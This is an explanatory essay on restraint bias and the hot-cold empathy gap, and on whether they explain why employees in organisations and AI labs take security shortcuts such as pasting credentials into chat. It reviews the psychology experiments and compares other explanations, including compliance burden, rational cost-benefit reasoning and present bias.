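# Restraint bias and security shortcuts in organisations and AI labs

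## What are restraint bias and security shortcuts?

Restraint bias is the tendency to overestimate one's ability to control an impulse, which leads people to expose themselves to more temptation than they can handle. The idea comes from psychological research, mostly on hunger, smoking and tiredness. Someone takes a security shortcut when they knowingly depart from a secure practice to save time or effort, without intending harm. Restraint bias could plausibly help explain these shortcuts, but this is an inference that the laboratory studies did not test.

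In an ordinary case, an engineer supports her company's rule against sharing credentials, the passwords and access keys that let a person or program into a system. At 11:30 one night, a data-processing job keeps failing. A colleague in another time zone could fix it but lacks the key, and the approved way to give him access requires a form and a signature from someone who is asleep. She pastes the key into the team's chat. The job runs, and she goes to bed intending to delete the message in the morning.

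The engineer is invented, but people do this a lot. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) describes staff pasting access keys into workplace tools such as Slack, often to speed up troubleshooting. Of the internal leaks the company recorded in 2025, 28% happened entirely in such tools. Of those, 56.7% were rated critical, compared with 43.7% of the leaks found only in code, which usually has to pass reviews and automated checks. In January 2026 GitGuardian retested credentials that had leaked into public code and were still valid in 2022, and more than 64% of them still worked. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked credentials, so it has an interest in the problem looking large. Its figures also count only exposed keys, so they don't show how many of these people knew the rule or had expected to follow it.

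### The forecast and the moment

In *The Restraint Bias*, Nordgren, van Harreveld and van der Pligt (2009) reported four studies in which people overestimated their control over their impulses, and this inflated belief led them to expose themselves to more temptation. For example, someone who is sure he can resist cake has no reason to keep it out of the house.

Giving in is therefore not itself restraint bias. If the engineer had the bias, it affected an earlier decision. Suppose that in the spring the security team offered to replace her permanent key with one that expires after an hour, and she declined because it sounded like a nuisance and she thought she would never share a key anyway. Restraint bias might explain that refusal, which left her with a permanent key when she gave in at half past eleven.

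Restraint bias stems from the hot-cold empathy gap, the economist George Loewenstein's term for the difficulty of predicting, while calm, how one will act when hungry, tired, craving or under pressure. People in a hot state also mispredict what they will want in a cold one, as when hungry shoppers buy food that they will not want once they have eaten. Nordgren (2007), in his doctoral thesis *Thinking about Feeling*, relays Loewenstein's explanation for the gap. People can remember that they were hungry, why they were hungry, and that it was the hungriest they had ever been, but they cannot call up the feeling itself, so they leave it out of their plans. Nordgren adds that because people spend most of their time in a cold, or calm, state, they will generally overrate their restraint and take too few precautions.

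Young smokers can badly underestimate how likely they are to keep smoking. Nordgren cites a study that asked high school students who smoked whether they would still be smoking five years later. Among those who smoked less than one cigarette a day, 15% expected to be smoking and 43% were. Among those who smoked a pack a day, 30% expected to be and over 70% were. The empathy gap may not be the cause of these errors, since the students may simply not have known how addiction develops.

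It is unclear how far these findings apply to an office, because most of the evidence concerns bodily drives. In 2007 Nordgren knew of only one published study that had found the gap outside them. Students agreed to perform an embarrassing mime for a little money in a week's time, but far fewer were willing when the day came. He called the extension to other emotions tentative. The engineer was tired, and Nordgren counts fatigue as a bodily drive. Her irritation with a failing job and her wish to be finished are further from what the experiments tested. Effort, incentives, deadlines and habit could each explain what she did, even if she had not misjudged herself.

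### Shortcuts, mistakes and sabotage

The engineer's post is a security shortcut because she knows the rule, agrees with it and breaks it to get the job running. Posting the same key in the same chat would not be a shortcut if someone did it by accident while trying to paste a web link, if a new employee did it because nobody had told him the rule, or if someone did it so that a competitor would find the key.

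Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, draws a similar distinction for factories and oil rigs. It separates errors, which people do not intend, from violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. Errors include pressing the wrong button and doing the wrong thing while believing it is right, often for lack of training. Shortcuts count as violations. HSE describes violations as usually well-meaning and rarely malicious, and says most come from wanting to get the job done efficiently.

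*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, makes a similar division. Negligent insiders generally know the security policy and choose to ignore it, for instance by letting someone follow them through a secure door or by putting off updates. Accidental insiders make mistakes, such as mistyping an email address. Malicious insiders set out to do damage, for gain or over a grievance. CISA classes negligence as an "unintentional" threat, which makes sense if the word refers to the harm, since negligent insiders choose to ignore the policy but, unlike malicious ones, don't intend the damage.

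The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A better screen layout helps the person who pasted the wrong thing, and training helps the new recruit. Sabotage calls for an investigation and discipline. None of these remedies helps much with the engineer, who already knows the rule. HSE recommends designing violations out, making them easier to detect, and checking that the rule is practical. It also warns that the categories blur, and that people often mistake a badly trained worker's error for a violation.

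Shortcuts can also become routine. NOPSEMA's *Human factors*, guidance from Australia's offshore energy regulator, distinguishes situational violations, which people commit because of time pressure or poor equipment, from routine ones, which most people in a workplace commit as normal practice. The engineer's violation was situational. By NOPSEMA's reasoning, it may become routine if the form still needs a sleeping colleague's signature next month. It would then be a workaround, which is a repeated way of getting work done that avoids a control.

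### Defaults, enforced controls and audits

The company can ask the engineer to be careful, or it can make security depend less on her care. One way to do the latter is to change the default, the setting that applies when nobody chooses another. If every key expires after an hour unless someone extends it, the key in the chat will stop working even if she forgets to delete it.

An enforced control is a technical or procedural barrier that the person doing the task cannot switch off alone. For example, a chat program might refuse to send anything that looks like a key, and only the security team could lift the block. A barrier that people can remove themselves may fail when they are tempted, as in a story Nordgren retells about the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge. Coleridge struggled with opium and hired porters to keep him out of the opium dens by force, but when the craving rose he hired a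 second set of porters to scare off the first. In software, the Push Protection feature on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, stops some common types of credential before they become public. GitGuardian thinks it has probably helped to hold down the number of leaks per project, though it is more likely to miss keys from newer vendors. Where a developer can dismiss the warning unaided, Push Protection is a useful reminder but not an enforced control.

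In an audit, someone other than the person doing the work checks whether practice matches the rule. In this case, a member of the security team could search the chat for keys every week and cancel any they find. The audit happens after the engineer has pasted the key, but it may still stop a thief from using it.

### What an AI lab has to protect

The most obvious asset is the model weights, the numbers that determine how an AI model behaves. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes them as the learnable parameters that encode an AI's core intelligence. Anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it.

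Research code can contain techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study of these techniques by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), reports that improved algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. That is nearly a threefold gain each year. A rival who steals such techniques could save years of work.

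A lab also holds credentials, which matter mainly because they give access to everything else. It holds user data, including conversations, uploaded files and billing details. It also has unannounced plans, such as launch dates, research directions and deals under negotiation.

Protecting research insights depends more on individual discipline than protecting model weights does. A lab can keep weights on a small number of secured servers. OpenAI says that its main shared code repository does not contain them, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Insights, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, and a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give one away. The experts they consulted rated weaknesses in personnel and process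 as highly feasible routes for attackers at every level of skill, from amateurs to states. Insights are hard to protect because their security depends on many small choices by many people, and the strictest alternatives, such as isolated facilities and limits on travel and remote work, would slow the lab's research.

### Why small lapse rates matter

The hypothetical figures below illustrate how much difference a modest error in self-knowledge could make. A "lapse" is a decision in which someone takes the shortcut.

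Suppose an employee makes 20 security decisions a day, or 5,000 over 250 working days, such as whether to lock her screen, whether to share a file with two people or the whole company, and whether to paste a key. She expects to lapse on 0.1% of them, or five times a year, but she actually lapses on 1%, or 50 times. She still does the right thing 99% of the time, so she isn't careless. But a company with 1,000 employees like her would have 50,000 lapses a year, or 200 every working day, instead of the 5,000 a year they expected.

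Most lapses do no harm. If one in 10,000 led to a serious breach, a company that believed its employees' forecasts would plan for one breach every two years but have five a year.

The 1% figure may not be too pessimistic. According to NOPSEMA, the best human reliability observed at work is around one error in every 100 steps for routine tasks that follow a procedure, and one in ten for complex, unfamiliar tasks. These rates cover errors, not violations, so they cannot directly replace the 1%. They do suggest that getting 99% of steps right is good performance for people following a procedure, even when nobody breaks a rule on purpose.

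The employee can underestimate her lapses by a factor of ten without being foolish. Suppose her forecast is exactly right for calm moments, and 95% of her decisions are calm. Those 4,750 decisions produce about five lapses. The other 250 come late at night or just before a deadline, and she lapses on 18% of them, which adds 45. The total is again 50. If she pictured an ordinary day when she made her forecast, she was right about that day but missed nine-tenths of her lapses. The hot-cold empathy gap would produce this kind of error in security, if it operates there.

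The calculation treats all decisions alike, but people may well take more care over model weights than over a meeting agenda. If so, the 50,000 lapses are less serious than they sound. Even if everyone had correctly forecast their own 1% lapse rate, the company would still have 50,000 lapses, though it would know to prepare for them.

In Kellogg School of Management's *The power of temptation* (2009), Nordgren argued that a system which assumes self-control will fall prey to restraint bias, and he thought it natural to ask whether business and political leaders need more oversight. He was extrapolating from studies of eating, smoking and fatigue. HSE also advises against assuming that people will always follow procedures, but does not base this on a theory of impulse. Both consider good intentions a weak safeguard, but they suggest different fixes. The company should stop relying on the engineer's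 forecast if she misjudged herself, but should start by changing the form if she judged herself correctly and the form was the problem.

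## What did the experiments on restraint bias find?

Nordgren, van Harreveld and van der Pligt proposed a chain of cause and effect:

1. Someone is calm, meaning fed, rested and free of cravings.
2. In that state they overestimate how well they can control an impulse.
3. They therefore expose themselves to more temptation, or take fewer precautions against it.
4. They give in more often than they would have with a humbler view of themselves.

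The four studies each tested part of this chain. They provide fairly good evidence that people who are confident in their self-control accept more temptation as a result. The evidence that calm people overestimate their self-control, rather than just being more confident than hungry or tired people, is weaker than the name "restraint bias" suggests. The studies all concerned tiredness, snacks and cigarettes, and did not test whether the findings apply to security.

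### The empathy gap behind the theory

Loewenstein, who described the hot-cold empathy gap in 1996, attributed it to people's limited memory for feelings. A simpler explanation is that people could appreciate a feeling such as thirst but don't think of it. Nordgren recalls that he and his colleagues took far too little water on a hike in Italy. He attributed this to the empathy gap, but a colleague replied that nobody had thought about water at all. If the colleague was right, a reminder should be enough to close the gap.

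In an earlier experiment, Nordgren asked people how much plunging a hand into icy water would affect their performance on a memory test. They underestimated the effect unless they had a hand in the ice at the time, according to National Geographic's *People who think they are more restrained are more likely to succumb*. The thesis describes a similar pattern in how people explain their own poor scores. Those who were in pain when they looked back blamed the pain, while those who were comfortable blamed things like poor concentration. In another study, Nordgren told calm participants to answer as if they were in the hot state, and they still underestimated its influence. He concludes that failing to think of the feeling does not fully explain the underestimate.

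Experience does not seem to help much either. Nordgren cites a 1984 study by Christensen-Szalanski in which most of the women who had planned to give birth without anaesthesia changed their minds once labour began. Women who already had children misjudged their tolerance for the pain as often as first-time mothers did. Being in one hot state also does not help people understand another. In Nordgren's experiments, hungry people understood fatigue no better than comfortable people did. The gap is also a matter of degree, so someone who is moderately tired may still not appreciate what exhaustion is like.

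Nordgren also mentions an early experiment on anger, which is not a bodily drive. People whom the researchers had made angry thought they were more likely to react aggressively to a noisy neighbour or a queue-jumper. He had not yet tested whether the angry or the calm people predicted their behaviour more accurately.

### Are calm people overconfident, or just more confident?

The first of the four studies used mental fatigue. Nordgren's thesis describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment. Seventy-two students at the University of Amsterdam memorised nine-digit numbers. They saw each number for 11 seconds and held it in memory for another seven before typing it in. Nordgren randomly assigned some students to do this five times and the others 30 times. *Step away from the cookie jar!* (Jarrett, 2009) reports that this took the first group about two minutes and the second about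 20. The students then rated their control over mental fatigue and said how much of next semester's studying they intended to leave until the last week.

The students who had done the short task rated their control at 5.60 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.09 for the tired students. The short-task group planned to leave 59% of their studying until the last week, compared with 53% for the tired group. The difference in study plans was only just statistically significant (p = .04), meaning that if the length of the task made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time.

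Since Nordgren assigned the tasks at random, the longer task probably did lower the students' ratings. It is less clear that being tired was the reason. Students who had struggled through 30 numbers had also learned something about how well they concentrate, and they might have given the same lower rating the next morning after a good night's sleep. The study also can't show which group was right. The researchers did not check how much anyone crammed, or whether those who crammed did worse.

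Nordgren acknowledges the problem of accuracy and illustrates it with an experiment that is in his thesis but not among the four published studies. Fifty-four men watched either an erotic film or a fashion show. They then read about a fictitious fertility study that would pay them €500 to abstain from all sexual activity for three weeks, and chose a penalty of up to €30 to pay if they failed. The aroused men rated their self-control lower and chose a larger penalty, €7.63 on average against €5.37. Nordgren notes that they might have been underestimating their self-control and taking a needless precaution.

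The second published study, on snacks, was meant to address this by recording what people did. The researchers set up a table outside a university cafeteria and approached people on their way in, who were mostly hungry, or on their way out, who were mostly full. Each person ranked seven snacks and chose one to take away. Anyone who brought it back uneaten a week later would get €4 and could keep the snack, which was worth about 35 cents. Of the 91 participants, the researchers excluded the 12 who did not intend to return their snack, usually because they would be elsewhere. That left 79 students and employees.

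People leaving the cafeteria rated their control over hunger at 4.91 out of 7, compared with 4.32 for the hungry people going in. Those who had eaten generally chose their first or second favourite snack, while the hungry people generally chose their second or third. A week later, 60% of the hungry group returned the snack, compared with 39% of those who had eaten. The difference in return rates has a p-value of .06 in Nordgren's thesis, just above the usual .05 threshold, although Kellogg School of Management called it significant in its press release on the published paper.

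All 79 people had said they intended to return the snack, but only 39 did. This is the only result in the first two studies that compares what people expected to do with what they did. It looks like good evidence that people overestimate their restraint, though some may have forgotten or decided that €4 wasn't worth the trip. In the hungry group, 40% also failed to return the snack, so the full people weren't the only ones who were wrong about themselves.

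Another weakness of the comparison is that the researchers did not randomly assign people to be hungry or full. People arriving for lunch might differ from people leaving it in other ways, such as how much of a hurry they are in, and a person in a hurry may grab a favourite snack without thinking about next week. The fatigue study did assign people at random but, unlike the snack study, did not measure their behaviour.

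### Does confidence lead people into temptation?

In the third study, the researchers manipulated confidence by giving 53 student smokers a sham test of impulse control and telling them, at random, that they had a high or low capacity for it. The smokers then had to watch the film *Coffee and Cigarettes* without smoking. They could choose to keep an unlit cigarette in another room, on the desk, in their hand or in their mouth. The more tempting the choice, the more money they would win if they didn't smoke.

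Smokers in the "low" group typically left the cigarette on the desk, and those in the "high" group typically held it in their hand. About 33% of the "high" group smoked during the film, compared with just over 11% of the "low" group, according to Live Science's *Temptation Harder to Resist Than You Think, Study Suggests*.

This is the best evidence for any link in the chain. Because the feedback was assigned at random, the two groups should have been about equally good at resisting cigarettes, so the difference in their choices must come from the feedback or from chance. Confidence therefore seems to cause people to accept more temptation.

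This study gives weaker evidence for the rest of the chain. The researchers did not assign people to cigarette positions, so they can't separate the effect of holding the cigarette from any direct effect of the feedback. A smoker who has just been told she has weak self-control might try harder, wherever the cigarette is. The numbers are also very small. If the groups were about equal in size, roughly nine people smoked in one and three in the other, and a standard chi-squared test on those counts gives a p-value of about .06.

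The confident smokers may also have made a reasonable bet. About 67% of them held out, compared with 89% of the others. If holding the cigarette paid at least a third more than leaving it on the desk, the confident group could have won as much money on average. Smoking has harms besides the lost prize, but accepting more temptation and failing more often doesn't by itself show that someone chose badly.

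For the fourth study, the researchers recruited 55 people through a smoking-cessation programme. All had gone at least three weeks without smoking. The researchers measured how much control participants thought they had over their impulses and how much they planned to avoid temptation. The more confident quitters were less likely to ask others not to smoke around them. As National Geographic reports, they were also more likely to spend time with smokers, keep cigarettes around and think they could have an occasional cigarette without really relapsing. Four months later, they were more likely to have relapsed.

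This study comes closest to temptation in ordinary life, because the quitters had a real goal and months in which they could relapse. However, it is purely correlational. *The Restraint Bias* states that exposure "led to higher rates of relapse", but the researchers did not assign anyone to more or less exposure. A quitter who lives with two smokers will encounter more cigarettes than one who lives alone, whatever she believes about her willpower. A quitter who was never fully committed may see no need to avoid smokers and may also relapse sooner. Someone who already thinks an occasional cigarette is fine is arguably partway to relapsing when the study begins.

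The findings are also in tension with earlier research. Nordgren notes that an overwhelming amount of work has found a sense of control to be beneficial, and he cites studies linking people's belief in their own ability to success in losing weight and quitting smoking. He argues that confidence helps up to a point. People who think they have no self-control may never try to quit, while people who think they have plenty may not take precautions. That seems sensible, and it fits his finding that even people in hot states rated their control above the middle of the scale. But it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody has said how much confidence is too much.

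Random assignment in the film study supports the link from confidence to exposure, and in the fatigue study it supports the claim that a tiring task lowers people's confidence. The evidence linking exposure to failure is correlational, both among the quitters and in the snack study, where people who chose less tempting snacks were more likely to bring them back. No study followed the same people from a randomly assigned calm or hot state through to failure.

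### Small samples and the trouble with ego depletion

The four studies had 259 participants in all (72, 79, 53 and 55). Most were students, and the researchers did not test whether the results hold for the wider population. With 36 people in each group, the fatigue study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was fairly large, at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals' scores vary). Small studies that reach statistical significance tend to exaggerate the size of the effect, because a modest result would not have been significant.

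The usual remedy is a direct replication, in which other researchers repeat the procedure with new and preferably more people. There is no known direct replication of any of the four studies, though a small or unpublished one would be easy to miss. The lack of replications isn't evidence that the findings are false, but it does mean they deserve less confidence than their frequent retelling might suggest.

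The history of a related theory, ego depletion, gives some reason for caution. According to this theory, self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves people with less for the next. Hagger and colleagues pooled 198 experiments and found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, which made ego depletion look like one of the better-supported findings in social psychology. But critics pointed out that journals tend to publish positive results, so unsuccessful experiments might have gone unpublished.

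Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, then tested the theory in 36 laboratories with 3,531 people. They preregistered their analyses, which means they committed to a plan before seeing the results. Each laboratory used one of two procedures to tax people's self-control, then measured it on a later task. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. They also calculated that the data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if the effect was around 0.30, the size they had thought plausible.

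This doesn't directly refute the fatigue study, because ego depletion is the claim that people control themselves less well after an effort, while Nordgren and his colleagues made a claim about what people believe. They only needed the longer memory task to make students feel tired, and it did. Students who did the longer task rated it 5.17 out of 7 for fatigue, and those who did the shorter one rated it 3.87.

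Still, the failure of ego depletion affects what the fatigue study can show. If twenty minutes of mental effort barely reduces self-control, the rested students may have judged themselves correctly, and the tired students may have been too pessimistic. The study would then show that people's estimates change with their state, but not that calm people overestimate their self-control. Longer or more severe tiredness may still damage self-control, in which case the theory would be more likely to hold for people working at midnight than for people who have just taken a memory test.

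The other concern is that restraint bias has not been tested jointly by many laboratories. The gap in self-control ratings between rested and tired students was about 0.66 standard deviations, and the gap between full and hungry people in the snack study was about 0.59. The ego-depletion effect was about as large before dozens of laboratories tested it together and found it to be nine-tenths smaller. Restraint bias would not necessarily shrink in the same way.

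### Avoiding temptation instead of resisting it

Overconfident people expose themselves to more temptation, which matters because temptation is hard to resist. A separate line of research suggests that people who seem good at self-control do surprisingly little resisting.

In their 2012 study *Everyday Temptations*, Hofmann, Baumeister, Förster and Vohs gave 205 adults beepers for a week and asked them to report their desires at various moments. People who scored higher on a self-control questionnaire reported less conflict between their desires and their goals, and tried to resist desires less often. This is surprising if self-control means winning inner struggles, because the most disciplined people should then struggle the most. These people may arrange their lives to avoid temptation, or their desires may cause them less trouble.

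Hofmann, Adriaanse and colleagues (2013) took a similar approach to dieting. They pointed out that it was unclear what separates successful dieters from unsuccessful ones. The two groups might differ in how often and how badly they want food, in their motivation, or in their mental capacity for control. They concluded that several parts of the process act together. A dieter who rarely wants cake could end up the same weight as one who constantly refuses it.

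In *Situational Strategies for Self-Control* (2016), Duckworth, Gendler and Gross propose that an impulse grows in stages and that people can intervene at any of them. A student who wants to study can go to the library instead of a friend's room, or stay in and put her phone in a drawer. Failing that, she can look away from the phone, remind herself why the exam matters, or resist the urge to pick it up. They argue that intervening earlier generally works better, because the impulse is weaker and takes less effort to control.

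Duckworth also tested this with White and other colleagues in the 2016 paper *A Stitch in Time*. In one experiment, they randomly assigned high-school students to remove temptations from their surroundings, resist temptations by willpower, or use no particular strategy. The students who changed their surroundings were the most likely to meet their study goals over the following week. In a second experiment, college students who changed their surroundings also did better, partly because they felt less tempted. These experiments provide some of the evidence missing from the study of quitters, because they randomly assigned people to a way of handling temptation and then compared how well they did. However, the students rated their own success over only a week, which is a much weaker outcome measure than relapse after four months.

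Milyavskaya and Inzlicht reached a compatible result in 2017, when they followed 159 university students through a semester. Students who experienced more temptation made less progress towards their goals. The effort they put into resisting made no detectable difference. As with the quitters, this is a correlation. Students with harder or less appealing goals might well both feel more tempted and make less progress.

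Nordgren lists several precautions. People can avoid the temptation altogether, weaken the impulse in advance (for example, with a nicotine patch or a meal before shopping), or attach a penalty to giving in. They have to take each precaution before the urge arrives, when, if the theory is right, it seems least necessary.

The two lines of research are awkward to combine. The questionnaires that identify people with "good self-control" rely largely on self-reports, including whether people say they are good at resisting temptation. In the beeper study, people who rated themselves highly had less trouble with temptation, but among the quitters, those who rated themselves highly sought out more of it. This may be because the questions differed. A general questionnaire also covers habits such as laziness and concentration, so a high score may reflect an orderly life, while Nordgren and his colleagues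 asked about control over a particular urge. Someone could truthfully report a disciplined life because she avoids cigarettes, not trusting herself near them. Testing this explanation would require giving both sets of questions to the same people and then recording which temptations they accept.

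## Does restraint bias explain why people skip security steps?

Restraint bias probably explains only part of why people skip security steps. The 2009 studies concerned mental fatigue, hunger and craving for cigarettes, not security rules. The Psychologist quotes the researchers' suggestion, which goes beyond their own results, that people experiment with addictive drugs because they believe they can overcome the addiction. Applying the theory to an engineer with a failing job and a slow form goes further still, and several other theories can explain what she did without restraint bias.

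### From hunger to deadlines

The fatigue study is the first reason to think restraint bias applies to security steps. Nordgren separates resisting something pleasant, such as a chocolate bar, from persisting with something unpleasant, such as revision. The fatigue study was about persistence, which is also what most security steps require. People get tired of typing a strong password, and someone who is fresh in the morning may not appreciate how tiresome it will be by the evening.

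Nordgren also groups emotions and moods with bodily drives, because all of them are feelings that motivate action and change what people notice. Irritation with a login screen and dread of missing a deadline would both belong in that group. His evidence for an empathy gap in emotions is limited, though, and comes mainly from the mime and anger experiments.

The gap could also affect the people who write the rules. In Nordgren's experiments, comfortable people judged impulsive behaviour more harshly than people who were hungry, tired or aroused. Smokers who were not craving a cigarette set themselves more ambitious targets for quitting than those who were. Similarly, a security manager who drafts a policy while rested may demand more than a tired engineer will do.

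However, Nordgren thought that empathy gaps for emotions might work differently, since bodily drives signal a need inside the body and emotions mostly respond to events outside it. His hungry participants had no special insight into fatigue, so what holds for one state may not hold for another. Besides affecting a person's feelings, a deadline makes the consequences of delay worse, and someone with perfect self-knowledge might skip the form for that reason alone. An office worker who logs in ten times a day also has many chances to learn what she does when the login fails.

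Restraint bias also doesn't explain the many shortcuts that people expect to take, because these people haven't overestimated their restraint. Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse (2013), in *"Comply or Die" Is Dead*, drew on interviews with 126 employees of a large energy company. Half of the employees shared passwords when a colleague needed access and lacked permission, and they expected colleagues to do the same for them. Some managers said it was common and acceptable for people new to a project to use someone else's login until they got their own access.

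Restraint bias therefore best explains cases where someone turns down a precaution because she is sure she won't need it, as the engineer did when she refused the expiring key. It is a poor explanation when someone breaks a rule every week and admits it.

### The cost of complying

In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) disputed the belief that people break password rules because they are careless. They collected 139 questionnaires and interviewed 30 people at a technology company and a construction company. Half of the questionnaire respondents wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank. One employee said he had to write his down because the company made him change it every month.

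Adams and Sasse blamed rules that did not fit the work and security departments that told staff very little. Employees who had never heard how attackers guess passwords thought a wife's maiden name was a safe choice. Many considered customer databases less sensitive than personnel files. But at the construction company, where the threats were obvious, people took exemplary care of their own passwords. Someone who believes a maiden name is hard to guess is making a mistake and not knowingly taking a shortcut. The employee who wrote down his monthly password did knowingly take one, because he could not remember so many passwords.

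They also described a vicious circle. People who have to get round one unworkable rule lose respect for the others. The security department sees more violations, concludes that staff are hopeless and brings in stricter rules, which take still more effort to follow.

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, turned this into a theory after interviewing 17 employees of two companies. The compliance budget is the limited effort a worker will put into security before starting to skip steps. Employees weigh the burdens and benefits of complying for themselves, and what they think those are for the organisation. Sasse, in *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, adds that how burdensome a step feels matters more than how long it takes, and that the burden builds up from task to task. A two-minute login may feel much longer if it interrupts difficult work. Whether the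 engineer fills in the form at 11:30 may depend partly on how many others she has already filled in that day.

The energy company's employees described this kind of weighing. Just over half had used personal, unencrypted USB drives to share sensitive data because the encrypted ones the company issued were slower. Others said they could not comply because the encrypted drives were too small for the files. Kirlappos and his colleagues then surveyed 1,256 people. In one question, a team had to share a large set of restricted files before a deadline, but setting up access for everyone would take about a week. The most popular response, chosen by 32.6%, was to email the whole archive to the group's mailing list. The people who chose it rated it four out of five for severity, so they could see it was risky.

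Threats of punishment had not stopped people from breaking security rules at another company, which one of the three researchers had studied. The company had publicly declared that any breach of its main security rules was grounds for instant dismissal, but enforcing this would have meant sacking half its workforce every month.

This is the best evidence on why employees skip security steps, but it consists mostly of the reasons people gave when asked. Someone who has broken a rule would rather say that the rule was unworkable than that she gave in. Restraint bias would be especially hard to find this way, because people who have it don't know that they do. Nordgren's work also shows that people who are comfortable when they look back on their behaviour tend to underrate the part that feelings played in it. The email question offered four ways of breaking the rules and no way of keeping them,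 so it can't show how many people would have expected to comply. The same small group of researchers, with Sasse at its centre, also produced most of this evidence.

The theory has nonetheless influenced practice. University College London's *Human-centred security policy* lists the compliance budget among the ideas that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used to make its advice more considerate of users. The centre's head cited a calculation by Sasse that the old password guidance amounted to memorising a new 600-digit number every month. However, the university was making the case for its own research, and a change in official advice does not show that people complied more afterwards.

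### When skipping is reasonable

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, went further and argued that people who ignore security advice are usually right to. He was writing about consumers, at Microsoft Research. His test is that advice does more harm than good unless

ΔCost < Δp × H

where ΔCost is the effort of following the advice for a year, Δp is how much it lowers a person's yearly chance of becoming a victim, and H is the harm a victim suffers.

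Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. The average user then loses six minutes a year, or 0.98 seconds a day. Even advice that stopped the attack completely would waste people's time if following it took longer than a second a day.

Herley applied the test to phishing, in which criminals use fake messages and websites to trick people into handing over passwords. He estimated that 0.37% of people fall for it each year. If each victim loses ten hours, the average loss is 2.22 minutes per user per year. Checking web addresses for one minute a day would take each user 365 minutes a year, 164 times as long. Customers also had little money at stake, because banks generally refunded them.

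The argument depends on knowing how often people come to harm, and Herley admits that nobody knows this for most attacks. His phishing figures are also old. More importantly, an office differs from a bank's website because one employee's stolen password can expose the whole company, and the employer, unlike the bank's customer, has to pay for the breach.

In a hypothetical firm with 1,000 staff, a new security step takes each worker two minutes a day. Over 220 working days, that adds up to seven hours and twenty minutes per worker and about 7,300 hours across the firm, roughly the working year of four people. At $60 an hour, that time costs the firm $440,000. A serious breach would cost it $10 million.

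If the step cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 10% to 4%, it saves the firm $600,000 a year on average, and the firm should want everyone to do it. But if the risk is spread evenly over the staff, one worker's compliance lowers that chance by only 0.006 percentage points. Suppose that causing a breach would be as bad for her as losing 500 hours, perhaps because she would lose her job. She is then giving up 440 minutes a year to avoid an expected loss of less than two minutes, so it is reasonable for her to skip the step even though this is bad for the firm.

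If the step only cuts the chance from 10% to 9%, it saves the firm $100,000 and costs $440,000. Skipping it is reasonable for both, and the firm should abolish the step.

Skipping a security step can also be unreasonable for both the worker and the firm. Suppose the firm offers multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, for its payroll system. It takes each worker ten minutes a year, and without it she has a 0.5% chance of a thief diverting her pay, which would take her 40 hours to sort out. Her expected loss is twelve minutes, not counting the stolen pay. If she still doesn't set it up, the time it takes is a poor explanation on its own, and restraint bias or procrastination becomes more plausible.

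These sums apply only if the two minutes come out of the worker's own time. If her manager gave her two minutes' less work, she would lose nothing by complying. Kirlappos and his colleagues found that organisations tend to set high targets for both productivity and security, then leave employees to settle the conflict. The sums also apply only if the firm bears the whole loss from a breach. Where a breach mainly hurts patients, customers or the public, a step could be a waste of money for the firm and still be well worth doing.

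Small security steps also add up. Fifteen two-minute steps a day would take half an hour, though each could look harmless to whoever proposed it. Herley compares this to villagers overgrazing a shared pasture.

### Putting it off

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. It could explain why someone who intends to install an update keeps clicking "remind me tomorrow".

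In the usual model, a person counts everything after today at a fraction of its value. Suppose that fraction is 70% for an employee who has to install an update. The update takes ten minutes, and each day's delay adds a risk she considers as bad as losing one minute. On Monday she compares installing it on Wednesday with installing it on Thursday. Both days are in the future, so Wednesday counts as 7 minutes and Thursday as 7.7 (70% of 11), and she plans to do it on Wednesday. On Wednesday, installing it now counts as the full ten minutes, while Thursday still counts as 7.7. She puts it off, and on Thursday she faces the same choice again.

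If she knows this about herself, she will want the computer to install updates automatically. If she doesn't, she will trust her Monday plan and see no need for automatic updates. That mistake looks a lot like restraint bias, but she can make it without being hungry, tired or craving anything.

In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2024) tested present bias by having people divide thirty to fifty minutes of real work between two weeks. He compared the choices they made two days ahead with those they made when the work was imminent. Present bias was stronger when the consequences were certain. Security steps seem likely to produce it, because the effort is immediate and certain while the breach is distant and unlikely. In the comments on the file-sharing question, most people described missing the deadline as a definite and severe loss, and a security breach as only a possible one. Reddinger did not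 study security, so this is an inference.

Some researchers have tried to make use of people's preference for doing security tasks later. In *A Promise Is A Promise*, Frik, Malkin and colleagues ran two online experiments with over 1,000 participants, who could ask for a reminder or schedule a security task for another time. Both options made people more likely to say they would install updates and turn on two-factor login, but not that they would set up automatic backups. In *Protect Me Tomorrow*, Peer, Frik and colleagues tested reminders and promises for changing a compromised password. The option to delay considerably increased the share of people willing to change it eventually, according to the summary for Foresight Institute's *2024 Norm Hardy Prize Seminar*.

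These results are about what people say they will do, which is a serious limitation when the theory is that people don't follow through. A present-biased person would readily promise to change her password next week and then put it off.

Better information may also help. In the survey for *Security Implications of User Non-compliance Behavior to Software Updates* (2024), people were most willing to update when they saw how the risk grows with each delay. This result is at least as consistent with Adams and Sasse's view that people lack knowledge as it is with present bias. Again, though, the survey measured willingness rather than whether people actually updated. There is even less evidence about programmers' work. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of the research, found one study that linked a preference for quick rewards to quick fixes in code.

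### How shortcuts become normal

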